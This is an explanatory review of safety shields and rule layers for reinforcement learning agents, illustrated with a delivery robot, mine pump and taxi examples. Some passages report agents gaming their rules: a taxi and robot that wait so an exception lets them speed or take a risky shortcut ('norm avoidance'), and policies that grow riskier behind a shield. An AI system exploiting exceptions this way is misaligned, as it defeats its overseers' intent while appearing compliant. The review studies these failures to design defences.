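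*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a replacement action may be safe but bad for the task. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent rank its preferred actions so the shield can pick the highest-ranked safe one.

When a shield replaces an action, the designer must also decide what the agent should learn from the blocked choice. The designer can punish the proposed action or credit it with the replacement's reward. Suppose people are near the path on 20% of trips, and the shield then sends the robot by the long route. If the robot credits the result to the shortcut, the shortcut appears to earn 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 10 = 11.6 on average. That is more than the long route's 10, so the robot learns to propose the shortcut every time, even when somebody is on the path.

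The robot has no near misses while the shield works. If the shield fails, or if someone removes it because the record looks good, the robot has two near misses per 100 deliveries at p = 0.02. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that under both options the shield must stay on after training, since punishment doesn't guarantee a safe final policy either. If a system keeps learning behind a shield, its policy can become steadily more dangerous without any change in the number of accidents. Engineers can check for this by recording how often the shield replaces an action.

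### Allowing a small risk

A classical shield, which allows no risk, would forbid the shortcut unless a detector showed when the path was clear. Probabilistic shields permit some risk. "Safe with probability at least 1 − δ" usually means that the chance of reaching a bad state at any time during a run is at most δ. Small risks add up over many actions, so checking each action separately can't guarantee this.

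Earlier probabilistic shields compared the risk of an action with that of the safest one available and blocked the action if the difference was too large. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that these shields did not guarantee any particular level of safety over a run.

Heck and colleagues also prove that, once some risk is allowed, no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. A small example shows why. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot to the north or south gate. Each gate has a safe exit and a risky exit that is certain to cause a near miss, and the managers accept a 50% chance of a near miss. A robot that takes the risky exit at only one gate meets this limit, whichever gate that is, but a robot that takes it at both gates is certain to have a near miss.

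When the robot is at the north gate, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done at the south gate. If it allows both risky exits, it fails to enforce the limit, but if it blocks either one, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit. When no risk is allowed, this conflict disappears, and the classical shield enforces the limit without interfering with policies that meet it.

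Heck and colleagues then define an optimistic shield and a pessimistic one. The optimistic shield calculates risk by assuming the policy would have acted as safely as possible wherever the robot didn't go. It never blocks a safe policy, but in the example it allows both risky exits. The pessimistic shield assumes the policy would have acted as dangerously as possible in those places. This guarantees that the risk limit is met, but the shield blocks both exits.

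A less restrictive shield can allow one risky exit and block the other. To build such shields, Heck and colleagues start by allowing only the safest actions. They then go through the agent's choices one at a time, allowing each only if the worst policy the shield would then permit still meets the limit. The order matters because allowing a useless risky choice early can prevent the shield from allowing a useful one later. Their online version repeats this process after every run, so it blocks a new risky choice at first and may allow it from the next run onwards.

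The table shows results for agents that learned to maximise reward without regard to safety. The risk limit is 20%, and "allowed" is the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged.

| Task | Risk without a shield | Classical shield: allowed | Earlier probabilistic shield: risk / allowed | Online shield: risk / allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 47.9% | 77% | 47.9% / 100% | 6.2% / 87% |
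| Small drone map | 24.0% | 21% | 24.0% / 100% | 16.0% / 54% |
| Large drone map | 91.2% | 16% | 13.9% / 92% | 19.7% / 73% |

The classical shield kept the risk at zero in all three tasks. The earlier shield did nothing in the first two, even though the agents exceeded the risk limit. In the third, the large drone map, the earlier shield met the limit and allowed more actions than the online shield did, but nobody could have relied on that in advance.

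Another solution is to make the policy allocate risk before the next state is known. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the policy has a risk budget, and with each action it also chooses how much of the budget will remain in each possible next state. Before the coin toss, the robot could assign a risk of 100% to the north gate and 0% to the south gate, for an average of 50%. The impossibility proof doesn't apply here because it covers shields that receive only the history and the proposed action.

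The same method can limit the chance of any near miss in 100 deliveries to 5%. At p = 0.02, one shortcut trip reduces the remaining budget from 5% to (0.05 − 0.02)/0.98, or about 3.1%, and a second reduces it to about 1.1%. The robot can then take the shortcut a third time with a probability of 0.011/0.02, or about 54%, and must use the long route after that.

### When the shield's facts are wrong

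The rules in a shield refer to facts such as "person near the path". A labelling function converts raw observations into true or false values for these facts. For a robot with a camera, this function is usually a neural network, and solving the game does not check the network's accuracy.

Suppose the robot always proposes the shortcut, and the shield sends it by the long route whenever a detector reports a person. With a perfect detector, there are no near misses. If the detector misses 1 person in 10, the near-miss rate at p = 0.02 falls to 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, within the limit of 0.01. If it misses 6 in 10, the rate is 0.012, above the limit. The shield records no broken rule in either case, because every near miss happens on a trip when the detector reported an empty path.

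How accurate the detector must be also depends on the site. At p = 0.02 it can miss half the people before the robot exceeds its limit, but at p = 0.05 only one in five. If the detector shares weights with a policy that keeps learning, an update could make it miss more people even though the rules haven't changed.

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) design a shield that accounts for the detector's errors. They use labelled examples to calculate a range for each error rate. After each observation, the shield updates a range of probabilities for each possible true state. It allows an action only if the action is acceptable with probability at least β for every value in these ranges.

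One of their worked examples translates easily to the robot. Suppose the path is clear with a probability between 40% and 60%. The detector reports "clear" 70–90% of the time when the path is clear and 20–40% of the time when somebody is there. After a "clear" report, the lowest possible probability that the path really is clear is

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 54%

and the highest is 87%. With β = 0.6, the shield blocks the shortcut despite the report.

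If the true error rates lie within the calculated ranges, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H, where γ is the lowest probability that an acceptable action keeps the system in the safe region for one more step. This bound falls quickly as H grows. Even with γ = 1 and β = 0.95, it is only 36% for 20 steps.

Scarbro and Mangal tested the method in simulation. In a task based on steering a taxiing aircraft by camera, their shield's lowest failure rate was 25.5%, compared with 35.5% for a shield that used a single best estimate of each error rate. But it got stuck, blocking every available action, in 21.5% of runs, compared with 15.5% for the simpler shield. In a grid with hidden obstacles, failures fell from 16% to 6%, but stuck runs rose from 52% to 80%. On a balancing task with informative observations, all the shields completed 97–99% of runs safely, so the extra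 caution brought no benefit.

These results show that a shield can't be judged by its failure rate alone. In the aircraft task, a shield that used only the latest observation failed in 8.5% of runs but got stuck in all the others. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) notes that shields can get stuck even when perception is perfect. An aircraft in flight can't wait for help the way a delivery robot usually can.

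A shield can also stop an agent from finishing its task even when it leaves some actions available. For example, Dargasz's blocked agent kept trying to cross an occupied bridge and never made a delivery.

### Repairing a broken assumption

If high water and methane do occur together in the mine, the shield has no correct action to offer, because its guarantees hold only if this never happens. The original construction by Alshiekh and colleagues counts any departure from the model as a win for the system, so the solver computes no response to it. This is reasonable in a proof that covers only environments that fit the model, but an adaptive system is likely to meet environments that don't.

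Georgescu and colleagues added a monitor that watches for broken assumptions and a program that repairs the specification. When the monitor detects a violation, the agent pauses and the repair takes four steps:

1. The program weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened. In the mine, it can simply delete assumption 2.
2. A solver checks whether the system can still keep all its guarantees.
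3. If it can't, the solver produces a strategy by which the environment could force a violation, and the program weakens the guarantees until that strategy no longer succeeds. It may need several rounds.
4. The solver calculates a new shield from the repaired specification.

In the mine, the pump can no longer satisfy both guarantees, so one must be weakened. Georgescu and colleagues treat an explosion as the greater danger and change guarantee 1 to "always (if high water and no methane, then next pump on)". Letting the pump run in methane to prevent a flood would also have been logically consistent.

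Repair during use is practical because the specifications belong to a restricted class called GR(1). Solving time grows polynomially with specification size for this class, but can grow doubly exponentially for full temporal logic.

The researchers trained agents in a simulated mine where high water and methane never occurred together, then tested them in conditions where the two could. The table gives averages over ten random seeds. It uses the repaired rules, and an episode counts as a success only if the agent never breaks them.

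| Method | Success in training | Success in the changed mine | Reward in the changed mine | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent, no shield | 0% | 0% | −672 | – |
| Agent with a fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 | 40% |
| Agent with a repaired shield | 100% | 100% | −765 | 19% |
| Fixed controller with the repaired rules | 100% | 100% | −1,018 | – |

When no action satisfied both original guarantees, the static shield allowed the agent's own choice. The repaired shield avoided those violations with little loss of reward, and the learning agent did much better than a static controller that followed the same rules. But the perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the test used the weaker rules produced by the repair, which no longer require the pump to run when the mine is flooding and full of methane.

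A second experiment is more convincing because the original guarantee stayed in force. In a modified version of the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine must never run out of oxygen. During the test, oxygen began to fall twice as fast as the specification assumed. A shield that stayed unchanged failed in every episode, while the repaired shield always succeeded. The average reward still fell from 225 in training to 59, so the repaired shield kept the submarine safe but didn't give the agent a good policy for the new conditions.

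### Learning the probabilities

Probabilistic shields require the probability of each outcome. The robot could estimate p from its own record, but after 20 uneventful shortcut trips its estimate would be zero, and a shield using that estimate would always allow the shortcut.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each estimate with an interval and calculate the shield for the worst values in it. After 20 trips without a near miss, a standard 95% interval for p runs from 0 to about 17%. A 5% risk budget would then allow the robot at most one shortcut trip in the next 100 deliveries, with a probability of about 30%. After 20 near misses in 1,000 trips, the interval is about 1.2% to 3.1%, and the same budget allows one trip and a 65% chance of a second. If p were known to be 2%, the budget would allow two trips and a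 54% chance of a third.

The resulting guarantee depends on the intervals including the true values, which they do with 95% confidence. If they do, the chance of a violation stays within the chosen limit. The 95% must cover all the intervals together, so a model with many possible transitions needs more data for each. Data alone can't prove that an outcome never happens, so engineers must either know which outcomes are possible or assume a minimum probability for every possible outcome.

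Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and a Pacman game. They used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met the safety limit whenever there was enough data to build them, but the smallest samples were too small for one version of Pacman. Shields that used single estimates often earned more reward but frequently failed to meet the limit with small and medium samples. The rewards under the robust shields approached those under a shield that used the true probabilities as the samples grew.

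Each safety figure came from 15 test episodes, averaged over three seeds, so the evidence for safety comes mainly from the proof. The experiments show how much caution reduces reward. All the samples came from a simulator. On the real site, 1,000 shortcut trips at p = 0.02 would cause about 20 near misses before the shield was ready.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect the data while the agent learns. Their method requires a list of possible transitions but not their probabilities. The agent counts the transitions it observes, and every 1,000 episodes the program recalculates the probability intervals and the shield. The shield allows an action if taking it, followed by the best actions afterwards, would keep the agent safe for the next 100 steps with a probability of at least 95%. If no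 action qualifies, the shield allows those within one percentage point of the safest.

This is a weaker guarantee than safety over a whole run, because the calculation restarts at every step and ignores risks already taken. The agent also bypasses the shield on 5% of steps and picks at random from all actions. Otherwise, the shield might block an action only because it had never been tried, and the agent could never collect the data to show it was safe. In two of the five test environments, keeping exploration within the shield stopped the agent from finding better routes.

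If the delivery robot chose at random on 5% of deliveries, it would make 25 unshielded shortcut trips per 1,000 deliveries, with 0.5 near misses on average at p = 0.02. That is well within the managers' tolerance, but collecting 1,000 shortcut trips would take about 40,000 deliveries.

Brorholt and colleagues repeated each experiment 100 times. In one task, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well. Without a shield, the final policy crashed in 99.2% of episodes. The learned shield reduced this to 3.9%, but the average reward fell from 30.4 to 8.3. With a shield that used the true probabilities, the agent averaged a reward of 19.9 and crashed in 4.5% of episodes, so much of the lost reward came from uncertainty about the probabilities and not from the safety requirement.

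Results were worse in an aircraft task, where the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. The other aircraft changed altitude at random, so learning its behaviour took more data, and usually no action met the shield's 95% standard.

A shield's lookahead can matter more than the accuracy of its estimates. In another task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, then follows it for 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the risky road and had an accident in 40.1% of episodes, while with 100 steps or more it had none.

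### What is lost when the shield adapts

A fixed shield gives engineers one set of rules to inspect and test, but an adaptive shield can change after the test. Specification repair can also weaken the guarantees, because a repaired specification is designed to permit everything the old guarantees permitted, and sometimes more. None of the four steps makes a guarantee stricter again, so a rare event could permanently weaken the mine's flooding rule. The program works without human approval, but the repairs are readable, so an engineer could review each new rule. It would be sensible to require this review whenever a repair changes a guarantee rather than only an assumption.

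The timing of updates can also undo a guarantee. Heck and colleagues prove that a shield updated at every step may allow an unsafe policy, even if each version of the shield is safe on its own. Suppose the shield at the two gates starts by allowing only the safe exits and updates after the coin toss. If the robot is at the north gate, allowing the risky exit there brings the total risk to 50%, which is acceptable. The same calculation would have allowed the risky exit at the south gate, so a near miss was certain whichever way the coin landed. Updating only between runs prevents this because the shield is fixed before the toss.

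Frequent shield updates can also disrupt learning. In three of the environments used by Brorholt and colleagues, rewards dropped after the shield changed because the agent had different actions available. When the agent had to get past a stationary predator, updating every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised the share of unsafe episodes from 4.5% to 9.7%. In the gravity task, the same change lowered it from 3.9% to zero, so no update schedule is safe in general.

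An adaptive shield also depends on data produced by the agent's behaviour. In the aircraft task, the agent visited high-reward states more often, which narrowed their intervals and made them look safer than states it had rarely tried. The shield then kept the agent on a familiar but imperfect route. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) deals with part of the uncertainty by giving the shield a fixed safety budget, which the shield uses up as it infers unknown features of the environment from observations.

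More data doesn't help if the environment has changed. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the true probabilities stay fixed, and the intervals in robust shielding depend on the same assumption. Suppose the robot records 20 near misses in 1,000 shortcut trips while the path is quiet, then 50 in the next 1,000 when people return. The combined record gives a 95% interval of about 2.7% to 4.4%. This interval is narrower than the one from the first 1,000 trips, but it excludes the present rate of 5%, so a shield calculated for a worst case of 4.4% would still allow too many trips.

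## Rule layers for ethical, legal and social norms

A shield's specification usually lists things that must never happen. Norms, meaning obligations, permissions and prohibitions, are harder to write in this form. Most have exceptions, and two norms can demand opposite things. Some apply only after a breach of another norm. Suppose the managers of the work site give the robot these written rules:

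- The robot must not use the footpath.
- If its delivery is late, it may use the footpath.
- If it is carrying a first-aid kit to an accident, it must take the shortcut.
- If it is on the footpath without permission, it must drive at walking pace.

The rule about walking pace is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which is a duty that arises when the system has broken another one. It resembles an exception, but the first breach still counts. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, use a well-known example about holiday cottages. A cottage must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. Cottages by the sea are an exception and may have a fence of any colour. Inland, a white fence is better than a green one but still a breach. Similarly, a robot that keeps to walking pace on the footpath without permission is still breaking the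 rule against being there.

Deontic logic deals with obligation and permission. Its best-known system, standard deontic logic, can't represent the cottage rules. Having a white fence implies having a fence, so in this logic a duty to have a white fence implies a duty to have a fence, which contradicts the ban. Once two duties contradict each other, the logic makes everything obligatory. The robot's rules would fail in the same way, because driving slowly on the footpath implies being on it.

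### Reasoning with exceptions

Defeasible deontic logic handles exceptions by letting one rule block or override another. It has strict rules, which always hold, and defeasible rules, which hold unless something defeats them. It also has "defeaters", which can block a conclusion but never establish one. The robot's rules for choosing a route could be written like this:

shortcut → footpath (taking the shortcut counts as using the footpath)

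⇒ forbidden(footpath)

late ⇝ footpath (a defeater)

first-aid kit ⇒ obligatory(shortcut), ranked above the ban

The facts of each delivery then determine the result.

| Delivery | Rules that apply | Status of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The ban | Forbidden |
| Late | The ban and the defeater | Allowed but not required |
| First-aid kit | The ban and the higher-ranked duty | Required |

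"Counts as" rules connect abstract norms to things a system can detect. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) gives the example of a car that must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if this is safe. A program needs a rule that turning right counts as proceeding, or it won't treat the permission as an exception. It also needs a definition of "safe", such as a rule that moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe.

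### The normative supervisor

In 2021, Emery Neufeld and colleagues built a rule layer for learning agents based on this logic, which they called a normative supervisor. Before each action, it works through these steps:

1. A labelling function turns the current state into facts, such as "delivery late".
2. A translator combines the facts with the norms. It adds rules stating that the agent can take only one action at a time, so a duty to take one action forbids all the others.
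3. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives which actions are forbidden.
4. The supervisor removes those actions, and the agent picks the one it values most from the rest.
5. If every action is forbidden, the supervisor recommends those that break the norms least.

Unlike most shields, the supervisor needs no model of how the environment responds to actions. Without one, it can't look ahead, so it may allow an action that leads to a state where every option breaks a norm.

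The 2022 paper used the same theorem prover during training. After each action, the program checks whether the prover can derive that the action was forbidden. If it can, the agent receives a penalty of −1 in a second reward, separate from the reward for its task. The agent can then learn to avoid situations that lead to violations.

The experiments used a small version of Pac-Man with one ghost on a 5-by-3 grid. Eating the ghost earns 200 points, but the norms require Pac-Man to be "benevolent". Under further rules, eating a person is not benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. Agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

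| Training | Supervisor on in the test | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Score only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| With punishments | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| With punishments | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The supervisor alone stopped the violations but ruined the agent's play, because the agent had learned a strategy that included eating the ghost. Punishment alone removed five-sixths of the violations. The combination won the most games and had the highest average score, with only one ghost eaten in 1,000 games. That happened by accident, when Pac-Man swallowed the pellet that made ghosts edible just as it ran into one.

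In a larger maze with two ghosts, training with punishments reduced the number of ghosts eaten. With the supervisor on, an agent trained only on score ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games, probably because it kept getting trapped between two edible ghosts and had to eat one. An agent trained with punishments ate 34 without the supervisor and 21 with it.

### Whether the size of the punishment matters

According to the paper's abstract, the method is effective whatever the size of the punishment. The proof is that raising the punishment for every violation from 1 to 5 makes each policy's total punishment five times as large, so the policy with the least punishment stays the same.

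That is enough if the agent gives the norms strict priority over its task. But one of the two methods in the paper adds the punishment to the task reward with a weight w, so the size of the punishment matters. If the robot receives a punishment of size m whenever it takes the shortcut on an ordinary delivery, the shortcut is worth 12 − wm, and the robot takes the long route only if wm is above 2. With w = 1, a punishment of 3 is large enough but a punishment of 1 is not. The designer still has to find the right weight, as with any penalty in the reward.

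The experiments don't settle the question, because every punishment in them was −1. They also show that a trained agent can differ greatly from the policies in the proof. With the supervisor on, the agent trained with punishments ate 1 ghost in 1,000 games, compared with 142 without it, and won more often. Nearly all of its violations were therefore avoidable, and training had not found the most compliant policy.

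Strict priority caused a different problem in the larger maze, where the agent had to estimate values from a few features instead of storing one for every state. For the whole game, the agent stayed at its starting position, where it could not break any norm.

A single punishment also treats a bad breach and a mild one alike. Suppose a robot on the footpath has three options: turn back, continue slowly or continue fast. It must turn back, and if it doesn't, it must continue slowly. Because the robot can take only one action, the duty to turn back forbids both others, so the robot receives the same punishment for continuing slowly as for continuing fast. The paper acknowledges this weakness and suggests graded penalties as a remedy.

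### Ranking the norms

Hatschka and colleagues replaced SPINdle with answer set programming (ASP), in which a solver searches for sets of conclusions that fit a list of rules. They wrote each norm as a "weak constraint", which the solver may break for a penalty. Each constraint has a level and a weight, and the solver minimises the total weight of broken constraints at the highest level first, then at the next level down. This lets them write a contrary-to-duty obligation separately from an exception, but someone has to rank all the norms against one another.

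In the two-ghost maze, Pac-Man ate 31 ghosts in 1,000 games with the ASP supervisor and 43 with the original, a difference that could be due to chance. The ASP supervisor's average running time was 6.7 seconds, compared with 10.1 for the original. When Pac-Man was allowed to eat orange ghosts but not blue ones, the number of blue ghosts eaten fell from 10 to 1, and the share of games won fell from 94% to 91%. Hatschka and colleagues think their Pac-Man prioritized avoiding forbidden ghosts over winning.

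Even this simple ban took a lot of work to write down. The solver could not infer what leads to eating a ghost, so the researchers had to list the relative positions from which a move might end in a collision. They expect more trouble with norms such as "see to it that the child stays dry", which can require keeping the child indoors before it rains.

Even when the state is labelled correctly, the policy also needs enough information to act on the norm. In the 2022 experiments, a new norm permitted Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts. The theorem prover applied it correctly, but the punished agent still avoided ghosts of both colours because its inputs gave the number of nearby ghosts without their colour. After the researchers added colour to the inputs, the agent ate 0.81 blue ghosts per game.

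### Stakeholders who disagree

So far, one person or team has written all the norms. But a taxi company, its passengers and the police may disagree about when a traffic rule applies. The doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) presents π-NoCCHIO, a system that represents each stakeholder by an "avatar", a set of arguments and the conditions under which the stakeholder would raise them.

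The avatars argue about one norm at a time, and only about whether it applies. For example, when the norm is that a car must not stop on the road, the company's avatar objects that the vehicle is a taxi, which may stop briefly for passengers. The police avatar replies that there is a parking space nearby. A program then accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects the arguments those attack, and accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected. It repeats these steps until nothing changes. Here it accepts the argument about the parking space and rejects the taxi exception, so the norm applies.

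This calculation took about 6 milliseconds on a laptop for a graph of 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks. If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders decides between them, so whoever sets the ranking has a lot of influence. If it is still undecided whether the norm applies, the program treats it as not applying. An unresolved disagreement therefore always favours the agent, which is a questionable default for a safety rule.

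The avatars judge the result of each action during training. The agent learns one set of values for reward and another for expected violations, and it puts violations first. In one of Alcaraz's examples, a taxi is about to pick up a customer in a city with a speed limit of 50 km/h:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |
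| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |

The taxi continues to the parking space at 50 km/h. A looser version of the rule allows a set number of extra violations to gain more reward.

Alcaraz tested the system on a simulated taxi in a 10-by-10 grid, with norms against speeding, stopping on the road and driving on the pavement. After two million learning steps, which took about ten minutes, the taxi avoided violations and earned 77 of the 79 points it could get without breaking a norm. It missed the other two because its time readings were too coarse to show when morning ended and the norms changed. When the looser version allowed one violation, the taxi cut across the pavement.

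After training, the designer can remove the avatars, which keeps the stakeholders' reasoning private. But then nothing checks the taxi's actions, so its compliance depends entirely on what it has learned.

### Changing the policy instead of the reward

Another approach keeps the reward unchanged and modifies the trained policy until it meets an obligation. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) use the example of a drone carrying biohazardous material to a hospital in high wind. The reward favours the shortest route, which passes over a playground. The designers add an obligation to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 75%.

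The algorithm starts from the policy with the highest reward. While the probability of avoiding the playground is below 75%, it adjusts the policy in the direction that raises this probability fastest. Once the probability reaches 75%, it adjusts the policy to raise the reward instead. In the experiment, the probability settled around the threshold and the expected reward fell from 142 to almost 120. This shows the designers how much reward they lose by meeting the obligation, which a penalty weight would have hidden.

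The researchers also considered a conditional rule that let the drone fly over the playground if it had first stopped at a checkpoint for a safety inspection. Stopping there should have been the better option, but the policy that did so earned less than 40. The drone chose its actions from its current position alone, so it couldn't remember the inspection and switch to the faster route afterwards. Norms often depend on past events, and a policy can use such a norm only if its inputs include the relevant history.

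*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) continues this work with an algorithm that changes a policy one action at a time. It starts from a policy that meets the obligation. In each state, it considers only the actions that leave a high enough probability of meeting the obligation, and switches to the most rewarding of these if that raises the expected reward. It stops when no single change helps.

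The resulting policy may be far from the best, because improving it further could require changing two actions together. The algorithm got stuck this way in a test problem with only six states. Adding random changes helped, but with the harder of two obligations, the algorithm found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

The proof that the algorithm never breaks the obligation also appears to have a gap, because the algorithm compares the probability in each state with the limit separately. Suppose a robot must reach the depot safely with a probability of at least 50%. It has a 50% chance of getting past the first junction and always arrives safely from the second junction, so it just meets the limit. The algorithm could then switch to an action at the second junction that has a higher reward but succeeds only 60% of the time, since 60% is still above the limit. The robot's chance of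 reaching the depot safely from the start would fall to 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. Recalculating the probability from the starting point after every change would prevent this.

Both methods need a model of the environment, and Makarova and Abbas's method does not yet handle conflicts between norms. Checking can be practical for fairly large models. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas checked obligations on a model with 50,000 states in about 20 to 25 seconds per obligation, which is too slow to do before every action but fast enough to do before each release of a new policy.

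### Norms learned from examples

Many social norms have never been written down, so some researchers try to learn them from behaviour. Deane and Ray (2025), in *Symplex*, describe a system that trains a policy and looks for an action that the policy prefers but experts never take. A second program generalises from such actions to a readable rule. The system penalises the actions this rule covers, retrains the policy and searches again.

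In a traffic simulator, Symplex learned that cars must stay on the road and must not enter a junction on a red light. Deane and Ray then added demonstrations in which drivers left the road to get round a pothole. The system learned a rule against driving into the pothole and gave it a larger penalty than the older rule, so the car drove round it. The car still incurs a penalty for leaving the road, so the new rule is not quite an exception to the old one. This example shows that the idea can work, but Deane and Ray report no error rates.

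The absence of an action from the demonstrations is weak evidence that a norm forbids it. Alcaraz makes this objection to an earlier method, which could see people taking the lift to the tenth floor and wrongly conclude that the stairs are forbidden. That method also assumes that nobody in the data was breaking the rules. Symplex lets a person reject a proposed rule, which helps if the person knows the site well enough to spot a mistake.

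Alcaraz's program, ARIA, takes a known norm or decision and learns the exceptions to it from data. One test used 200 cases based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. ARIA predicted 98.4% of the choices in the test data and presented its reasons as a graph of arguments. Such a graph describes what people chose, which may differ from what a car should do.

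### Norms added after training

Norms also change while a system is in use. A filter such as the normative supervisor can apply a new rule immediately, although the agent may perform badly until it adapts. π-NoCCHIO can't do this because its agent can only follow norms it trained with. An operator can switch those norms on or off during use, but so could an attacker who broke into the system. Alcaraz suggests leaving the most sensitive norms without a switch.

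Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to keep an agent working without retraining when a new norm makes its policy unacceptable. If the policy is about to break the norm, an answer set solver plans the next few actions to avoid violations or keep the penalty for them as low as possible. For example, if a site banned robots from the loading bay during lunch, the solver could plan a route around the bay. The plan covers a limited number of steps, so it could still lead the robot into a violation after those steps.

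### Norm avoidance

In one version of Alcaraz's taxi test, the taxi received no penalty for waiting while it was empty. An exception in the norms also allowed it to speed if it was carrying a passenger in the evening, because the passenger was then likely to be late. The trained taxi broke no norm, but it waited until evening to pick anyone up and then drove fast.

Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance" and compares it to people getting a dog during the COVID-19 lockdowns so that they were allowed outside. It resembles reward hacking, but the agent does complete its task, in a way the norm's designers did not intend.

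The delivery robot's rules have the same weakness. Suppose the robot loses 1 in reward by waiting at the depot until a delivery counts as late. It can then earn 12 − 1 = 11 by waiting and taking the shortcut, compared with 10 for the long route. At p = 0.05, it has five near misses per 100 deliveries. Neither a larger punishment nor strict priority for the norms would help, because the robot never commits a violation.

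The managers want late deliveries to arrive, so closing every exception would be the wrong solution. Alcaraz's definition therefore starts from an agent that does what a norm forbids while an exception is in force, and recognises two excuses. The first is that something outside the agent's control triggered the exception and the agent had no compliant way to reach its goal. The second is that the agent triggered the exception while pursuing a legitimate goal it could not have reached otherwise. The formal wording seems to require both excuses, but either one is enough in the test cases.

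To apply the definition, the agent learns how likely each action is to switch a norm off. It is responsible for the exception if it took an action when another would have made the exception less likely. The simplest remedy, called Lex, ranks actions in this order:

1. fewest violations
2. fewest breaches of norms that the agent itself switched off
3. highest reward

Under Lex, the robot that waited at the depot has to take the long route. A variant called Lex-C adds two criteria that rank ahead of reward: whether an action reaches the goals, and then how well it complies with norms that something other than the agent switched off. Lex-O also makes an allowance for agents that switch off a norm while pursuing another legitimate goal.

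Alcaraz tested these remedies on six small problems, each with an everyday interpretation.

| Situation | Intended behaviour | Remedies that achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks the road and there is no detour | Drive on the pavement | All three |
| An obstacle blocks the road but there is a detour | Take the detour | Lex-C, Lex-O |
| An energy system uses too little shared power so that it may buy and store more | Use the right amount and buy none | All three |
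| The same system uses less because it is sharing with neighbours | Share, then buy | Lex-O |
| A tram waits for extra passengers, then speeds because it is late | Leave on time | All three |
| A tram waits at a very busy stop, where collecting passengers is a goal | Wait, then keep to the speed limit | All three |

A policy that ignored the norms and maximised reward behaved as intended only in the first situation. This baseline is easy to beat, and comparing against an ordinary norm-following agent would have been more informative. The problems are also tiny and involve no chance. In a real system, the agent would have to estimate how likely each action is to switch off a norm, and a small error could make it responsible for something it had not caused.

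The definition of responsibility leaves out the agent's reasons unless the designer has listed them as goals. If a robot is late because it let a pedestrian pass, it counts as responsible for being late, since it could have driven on. Lex would then deny it the shortcut. This mistake is safe on this site but could be serious for an ambulance. Alcaraz also warns that two agents could switch off each other's norms, which none of the remedies covers.

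### Written rules and learned ethics

People can read, debate and correct written rules before a system is released. A theorem prover can apply the rules to situations that never came up in training and show which rule led to each decision. These are strong reasons to encode legal duties as rules, since those duties already exist as text and somebody has the authority to change them.

Written rules can be incomplete, and people disagree about them. The Pac-Man rules did not cover a collision at the pellet, and the taxi rules made it worthwhile to wait for evening. Alcaraz accepts that some readers may reject the intended answer even in one of the six test problems, the energy system that shares with its neighbours. Written rules also work only as well as the labels they depend on.

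A system that learns from examples can pick up conventions that nobody has written down. It may also be less prone to norm avoidance, because well-behaved people don't usually demonstrate how to exploit an exception. But the examples may be biased, may include people who break the rules, and rarely cover unusual situations. Alcaraz also cites research showing that people hold machines to different moral standards from humans, so a machine that copies human behaviour may not do what people want from it.

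Systems such as Symplex and ARIA narrow this divide by turning examples into rules that people can read. On the work site, a program could propose a rule such as "wait when the cleaners are crossing". The managers could then decide whether it is a real norm, who is exempt from it, and whether the robot could itself bring about an exemption.

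## Restricting what the system may try

Shields and rule layers depend on somebody knowing which actions are dangerous. If nobody knows, the delivery robot could find out by trying, but this takes many trips. Suppose the managers want 95% confidence that fewer than 1 shortcut trip in 100 ends in a near miss. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100, the chance of n trips in a row without a near miss would be 0.99ⁿ. A clean record is convincing only if this chance is at most 5%:

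0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299

If the true rate is 1 in 50, the robot would have an average of about six near misses in 299 trips. The chance of having none is only 0.2%, so the test would almost certainly reveal the danger, but only by exposing people to it.

A stricter limit takes more trips to verify. To show that injuries happen on fewer than 1 trip in 100,000, the robot would need to complete almost 300,000 trips without an injury. The count also starts again whenever an update changes how the robot drives.

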